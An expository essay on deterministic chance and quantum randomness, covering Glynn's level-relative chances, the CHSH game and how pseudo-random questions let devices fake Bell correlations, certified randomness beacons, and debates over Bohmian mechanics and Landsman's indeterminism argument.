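Luke Glynn argued in 2010 that chances belong to levels of description. Genetics and statistical mechanics have probabilistic laws that hold even if the underlying physics is deterministic, and their probabilities guide belief and explain frequencies as chances should. This gives him an answer to Schaffer. If we hold fixed only the history as the higher-level science describes it, with the same coin, the same hand and roughly the same speed, then many possible worlds share that history and the laws, and the coin lands tails in about half of them.

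An opponent can reply that the coin then has two different chances of landing heads, 1/2 at one level and 1 at the other. Someone who learned the exact launch should use the second, which suggests that the first is only a guide for the uninformed. Glynn's side can agree that this person should use the second chance but deny that this makes the first only a guide. The Principal Principle applies only to people without better information, and nobody who tosses a coin by hand knows the exact launch.

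The method of arbitrary functions strengthens the case for deterministic chance because many different distributions of launch conditions give the same odds. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens values the method because it supports claims about tosses that nobody made, such as the claim that about half of another thousand tosses would have landed heads. Rosenthal goes further and identifies the probability of an outcome with the proportion of initial states that lead to it, provided the proportion is about the same in every region of initial states that isn't too small.

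The proportion of initial states that give heads depends on how we measure those states. We could invent a scale for spin on which the heads bands are nine times as wide as the tails bands, and a spread that is smooth on that scale would give heads a probability of about 0.9. *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos* makes a related complaint, that an earlier book by Strevens never explains what the measure over initial states is supposed to represent. We can prefer the ordinary scale because the spins people actually produce are surely spread smoothly on it and not on the invented one, but this is a fact about human hands that the mechanics of the coin does not explain. In a deterministic world, tracing the spread back through muscles and nerves to their own causes leads to the initial state of the world.

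The two sides agree about everything that could happen to a coin, so their dispute is partly about which features of chance matter most. One standard requires chance to remain even when all the facts about the past are known, which means a deterministic coin toss involves no chance. The other requires only that the odds be stable, independent of anyone's opinion, and the best guide for anyone who cannot measure the launch. By that standard, the coin has a chance close to 1/2 of landing heads. The second standard seems to fit ordinary usage better, since people call a toss fair without first finding out whether physics is deterministic.

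## Quantum measurements and the limits of any computable substitute

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a photon that hits a half-silvered mirror passes through or reflects by chance, and nothing about the photon or the mirror determines which. A record of the results cannot confirm this, because the output of a good cryptographic generator would look the same. Measurements on two separated particles provide better evidence. John Bell showed in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that no pair of separated programs can reproduce, whatever generators they use, unless they can predict which measurements the experimenters will choose.

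### A game that programs lose

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt simplified Bell's argument in 1969, and physicists now often present their version as a game. Alice and Bob sit in separate laboratories and cannot communicate during a round. A referee tosses two coins and sends one result, x, to Alice and the other, y, to Bob. Each result is 0 or 1. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b, and they win if

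a ⊕ b = x · y.

Their answers must therefore differ if both questions are 1 and agree otherwise.

Suppose that the players fix their answers in advance: a_0 and a_1 for Alice's two possible questions, b_0 and b_1 for Bob's. To win every time they would need

a_0 ⊕ b_0 = 0, a_0 ⊕ b_1 = 0, a_1 ⊕ b_0 = 0, a_1 ⊕ b_1 = 1.

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the XOR of the four left-hand sides is 0, but the XOR of the right-hand sides is 1. At least one equation must therefore fail, so the players win at most 75 per cent of rounds on average, which they can achieve by always answering 0. A shared generator doesn't help, since it only lets them change their set of fixed answers from round to round.

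Quantum players can share a pair of entangled photons in each round. If they measure polarisation at angles that differ by θ, their results agree with probability cos²θ. Alice measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. Their angles differ by 67.5° when both questions are 1 and by 22.5° otherwise. In every case they win with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85.4 per cent. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better. In 1,000 rounds they would win about 854, more than seven standard deviations above the 750 expected from the best fixed answers.

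Alice's results are half 0s and half 1s whatever Bob measures, so she cannot tell from them which measurement he chose. The same holds for Bob. This property is called no-signalling.

### Questions that the devices can predict

Suppose the referee takes the questions from a pseudo-random generator, and the players' devices contain the same generator and seed. Alice's device always answers 0, while Bob's computes x and answers xy. They win every round without quantum physics. Bob's device needs only the seed for Alice's questions, because it receives y from the referee. To make the record look quantum, the devices can XOR both answers with a shared random-looking bit and deliberately lose 14.6 per cent of rounds.

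Devices can reproduce the quantum result with only partial information about Alice's questions. If they have her question in 41.4 per cent of rounds, they can win all of those rounds and three quarters of the others, for an overall success rate of 85.4 per cent.

The trick would work even if the questions passed every statistical test. It would also work if the referee had tossed real coins beforehand and the devices had a copy of the results. The Kolmogorov complexity of the questions would then be high, but their complexity given the devices' memory would be close to zero. The primality tests that accepted specially built composites failed for the same reason, since the numbers they used were not independent of the composites they tested.

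Devices can also learn to predict the questions without being given the seed. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a device that receives all past questions between rounds. It goes through a list of all programs that run within some time limit and uses the first one that fits the questions so far to predict the next. If the referee's program is on the list, the device makes only finitely many mistakes and then predicts every later question correctly.

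Bendersky and colleagues admit that this attack is "very demanding" and works only in the long run. The number of rounds it needs depends on the generator. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm can predict the questions after about 40,000 rounds if they are the top bits of Mersenne Twister outputs, but no practical device could learn to predict them if they come from a cryptographic generator with a secret seed. Bendersky and colleagues consider a quantum generator the only complete defense, but they dislike relying on quantum physics to test quantum physics.

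### Photons prepared by a program

The same paper shows that a program cannot fully replace coin tosses in preparing quantum states. One source might toss a coin to decide whether each photon is polarised horizontally or vertically, while another tosses a coin to choose between the two diagonal directions. According to quantum mechanics, no measurement on the photons can reveal which source produced them. But if an unknown program makes the choices instead, an observer can eventually identify the source.

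The observer measures odd-numbered photons in the horizontal–vertical directions and even-numbered ones in the diagonal directions. The measurements that match the source reproduce half of the program's choices, so their results form a computable sequence. The other results are like coin tosses. The observer then runs all possible programs in parallel and stops when a program of p bits has printed the first k · p results of either sequence.

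There are 2^p programs of p bits, and coin tosses match the required output of any given one with probability 2^(−kp), so the chance of a false match at that length is at most 2^(−(k−1)p). With k = 21, these bounds add up to about one in a million over all lengths. In effect, the observer waits until one record can be compressed by a factor of 21. A modified method works even if up to about 21 per cent of the matching results are wrong.

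*Distinguishing computable mixtures of quantum states* (López Grande, Senno and colleagues, 2017) adds a proof-of-concept experiment in which two preparations that quantum mechanics treats as indistinguishable became distinguishable when pseudo-random choices replaced random ones. For a cryptographic generator, the search through programs would take far too long, so the two preparations would remain indistinguishable in practice.

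### Why a computable model would send signals

Perhaps nature produces measurement results with a deterministic program. To win more than 75 per cent of rounds, such a program would have to make at least one player's answer depend on the other player's question. The players might still be unable to send messages through this hidden influence, since it may look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

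Suppose that Alice's answers come from a program that ignores the questions, and that Bob knows the program. When y is 1, the players win if a ⊕ b = x, so Bob can compute a, combine it with his own answer b and infer x correctly with probability 85.4 per cent. If Alice repeats each bit of a message many times, he can read it, even though nothing passed between them. If no-signalling holds, Alice's answers must therefore be unpredictable to Bob. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) gives a version for infinite sequences, in which the answers for certain quantum correlations must be uncomputable if the questions are incompressible and independent and there is no signalling.

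Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, go further and give a protocol that exploits any computable model. Suppose that a function B(x, y, n) determines Bob's answer in round n and depends on Alice's question in infinitely many rounds. The players don't know B, but they know a limit t on its running time. They use two kinds of rounds:

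1. In a learning round, they enter questions on which they agreed beforehand. Bob picks the first program, from a list of all those that run within the limit, that fits his answers in every learning round so far.
2. In a signalling round, Alice enters one bit of her message as her question. Bob looks for a y for which his current program predicts different answers to x = 0 and x = 1. If he finds one, he enters it and reads Alice's bit from his answer.

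If the two kinds of rounds simply alternated, Bob might settle on a program that was right in every learning round and wrong in every signalling round. The schedule must therefore be unpredictable to any program that runs within the time limit t. A truly random schedule would work, but it would introduce something uncomputable into a world that is supposed to have only programs. Bendersky and colleagues show that a program can produce a suitable schedule in somewhat more time, roughly t(n) · log t(n) · n³ steps. Nisan and Wigderson's generator for removing coin flips from algorithms likewise runs longer than the tests it has to pass.

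Bob never knows when he has found the right program, but he makes only finitely many wrong guesses. If he needs M rounds of T seconds each to read the message, the message travels faster than light whenever the laboratories are more than M · T light-seconds apart. A deterministic model that reproduces the quantum correlations must therefore either be uncomputable or allow faster-than-light messages. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) credits Yurtsever with a similar argument that pseudo-random results would allow signalling if the sequence were long enough.

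The protocol fails if the model takes longer than the assumed time limit. Bendersky and colleagues defend the assumption with a physical bound on how fast matter can compute, about 5 × 10^50 steps per second per kilogram.

The theorem also gives no useful bound on M. A model could use a cryptographic generator with a hidden seed of 1,000 bits. In each round, the generator produces a bit r, Alice's answer is r, and Bob's is r ⊕ xy. The model can deliberately lose some rounds to match the quantum rate. Bob could read Alice's question if he knew r, but without the seed his answers look like coin tosses, and finding the seed might take 2^1000 trials. So the theorem rules out computable models that make signalling impossible, but not those that make it so difficult that no experiment people could carry out would detect it.

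### Randomness with a certificate

If somebody could predict the players' answers to every possible question, the answers would be fixed in advance and the players could win only 75 per cent of rounds. A higher rate therefore limits how well anyone can predict them. Stefano Pironio and colleagues calculated the limit in 2010. If the players win with probability w, between 0.75 and the quantum maximum, nobody can guess Alice's answer to a given question with probability above

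1/2 + 1/2 · √(2 − (4w − 2)²).

This equals 1 when w is 0.75, about 0.87 when w is 0.80, and 1/2 at the quantum maximum. The user doesn't have to trust whoever built the devices, because the guarantee assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, that the devices cannot communicate during a round, and that they cannot predict the questions. A pseudo-random generator can never have such a certificate, because anyone with the seed can predict its output. But the method needs some randomness to start with, since the questions must be unpredictable.

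A public service now uses Bell tests in this way. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a beacon that measures entangled photons and processes the results into nearly uniform bits. In its first 40 days, it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 bits after each success, for a total of about 3.8 million. Several parties record the steps in linked chains of hashes so that anyone can check the processing for tampering, though this check also relies on the security of the hash function. The bits are suitable for lotteries and other public draws, but not for secret keys, because they are published, like the RAND table.

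*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports a demonstration that used a single quantum computer and no Bell test. A client expanded a small random seed into a series of "challenge" circuits and sent them over the internet to Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 machine. Each circuit makes some of the 2^56 possible outputs more likely than others. The machine had to return an output within seconds, and the client later used supercomputers to check, for a sample of the circuits, whether the outputs tended to be likely ones.

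A quantum computer passes the test by running the circuit, whose output is decided by chance. A classical computer would have to simulate the circuit, which takes too long with known methods. The client certified 71,313 bits of entropy, just under nine kilobytes, using supercomputers that together performed about 10^18 operations per second. The certificate covers only a restricted class of attackers with realistic near-term methods, and a much faster way to simulate circuits would undermine it. The certificate therefore depends on computational limits, as the security of a cryptographic generator does, but these limits have to hold only for the few seconds the machine has to reply.

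### What the strings themselves can show

In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010), Cristian Calude and colleagues compared long strings from quantum devices with strings from mathematics software and the binary digits of π to see whether the bits themselves differed. They reported that finite tests inspired by algorithmic information theory gave evidence that the quantum strings were uncomputable. In a 2019 follow-up with a different quantum device, Alastair Abbott, Calude and others found no strong advantage for the quantum strings, and some of their results were ambiguous.

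Differences between such strings are hard to interpret because real devices are imperfect. In an example from Stipčević, photons arrive about every 1,000 nanoseconds at two detectors, each of which cannot register another photon for 40 nanoseconds after a detection. The next photon is then slightly more likely to register in the other detector, so successive bits have a correlation of about −0.04. A simple test would detect this correlation in 10,000 bits, and a suitable code could shorten that sequence by about 11 bits. The output of an AES generator would pass the same test.

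Finding no differences would not settle the matter either, since every finite string is the output of some program. Calude and colleagues also point out that uncomputable sequences need not be random. If x_1, x_2, x_3, … are random bits, the sequence x_1, 0, x_2, 0, x_3, 0, … is still uncomputable, even though every second bit is predictably 0. They see no reason in advance to assume that the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum results, guarantees algorithmic randomness.

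Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, argue that even an ideal observer could not determine which kind of randomness quantum results have. As an example, they compare Martin-Löf's definition with a weaker one by Schnorr, which uses only tests for which a program can calculate the probability of rejecting a sequence of fair tosses. Some sequences are random by Schnorr's definition but not by Martin-Löf's, yet an observer limited to ordinary computation cannot tell the two kinds of randomness apart. Evidence for quantum randomness therefore has to come from physics, as in a Bell test, and not from the bits alone.

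### Determinism beneath quantum mechanics

A Bell test does not prove that measurement results involve chance. Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic*, lists four assumptions that cannot all be true: that hidden facts determine the results (determinism), that quantum mechanics gives the right statistics, that no influence travels between the laboratories during a round, and that the experimenters' choices are independent of the hidden facts. A determinist must therefore reject at least one of the other three.

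Superdeterminism gives up the assumption that experimenters choose their measurements independently. In a theory by Gerard 't Hooft, the hidden state of the world determines both these choices and the results. This resembles the game in which the devices have the referee's seed, with the initial state of the universe as the seed. But sharing a seed is not enough to win the game, since two streams of bits from the same seed can look completely unrelated. The relevant information must also reach the particles in a form that affects the results. Esfeld (2015), in *Bell's Theorem and the Issue of Determinism and Indeterminism*, similarly argues that determinism alone does not make the choices depend on the measured system. That would take special initial conditions amounting to a conspiracy.

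In 2018, physicists used the colour of light from distant quasars to choose the measurements, so any common cause would have to have occurred more than seven billion years ago. No experiment can rule out a cause at the beginning of the universe. But anyone who takes that possibility seriously also has reason to doubt every randomised experiment, since a drug trial, for example, assumes that the coin tosses are independent of the patients' health.

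Bohmian mechanics keeps independent choices and allows influences between distant particles. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and the wave function guides their motion. In a spin measurement, a magnet splits the particle's wave packet in two. In a simple symmetrical case, the particle goes up if it starts in the upper half of the packet and down if it starts in the lower half, so the result is in effect a binary digit of the starting position. Under an additional rule, the distribution postulate, the starting positions follow the Born rule's probabilities. Bendersky and colleagues see no conflict between Bohmian mechanics and their theorem, because these positions are randomly distributed and nobody can know them exactly.

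### Where Bohmian mechanics gets its randomness

Landsman argues that this theory isn't really deterministic. In an endless series of quantum coin tosses, let h(n) be the particles' positions at toss n, and let g be the rule that turns positions into results. According to quantum mechanics, the results form a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. If a deterministic theory supplied both h and g, it would specify every result. But by a theorem of Chaitin's, a formal theory can determine only finitely many digits of a Martin-Löf random sequence. So h must come from outside the theory, which Landsman describes as coming from a random oracle.

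Landsman made the same case against both Bohm's and 't Hooft's theories in an earlier paper, *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020), where he concedes that his notion of determinism is stronger than the usual one. Ordinarily, a theory is deterministic if its laws and the exact initial state together fix everything that follows, and the theory doesn't have to supply that state. The baker's transformation is deterministic in this sense and still produces random sequences.

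Random initial conditions seem able to explain the randomness of the results, though Landsman also claims that they cannot, since they are fixed and everything afterwards follows from them. In *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026) replace the distribution postulate with a law that the initial configuration of the particles is Martin-Löf random relative to the Born probabilities. They prove that every computable series of measurements then gives a Martin-Löf random sequence of results. For repeated measurements on identically prepared, independent systems, the frequencies are certain to approach the Born values, whereas in the usual theory they do so only with probability 1.

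The measurements must be restricted to computable ones, because someone who knew where every particle started could turn each magnet so that the result was always "up". Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, call such choices "sneaky" and argue that making them would require uncomputable information about the initial configuration, so no experimenter could follow them as a procedure. The game has the same requirement, that the questions must not depend on what the devices contain.

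The new law has little observable content, because it concerns infinite sequences and any finite record is compatible with it. Its advantage is that it specifies which initial states are possible without mentioning chance. To get from long-run frequencies to a credence about the next result, Barrett and colleagues must also assume that the order of the measurements makes no difference to an observer's credences.

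Şahin (2021), in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, raises two other objections to Landsman's argument. The first is that the results might come from an algorithm that nobody could ever identify, in which case they would only seem random. This amounts to Shen's suggestion that the whole world has a short seed. Şahin adds that even an unknowable algorithm would have to violate either locality or free choice to reproduce the results of Bell tests. The second objection is that if time is finite, all the quantum coin tosses ever made form a finite string, which some program can print. This is correct, but the program may be no shorter than the string, and a list of everything that happens explains little.

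Landsman's argument against determinism assumes that the Born rule is exact, but he doubts that any probability rule in physics is. He allows that a deterministic theory might underlie quantum mechanics if the rule were only a very good approximation, as 50–50 is for a tossed coin. Antony Valentini has developed a version of Bohmian mechanics in which particles were once distributed differently and settled into the Born probabilities over time. Unlike a claim about infinite sequences, this could in principle be tested by looking for measured frequencies that depart from the Born rule.
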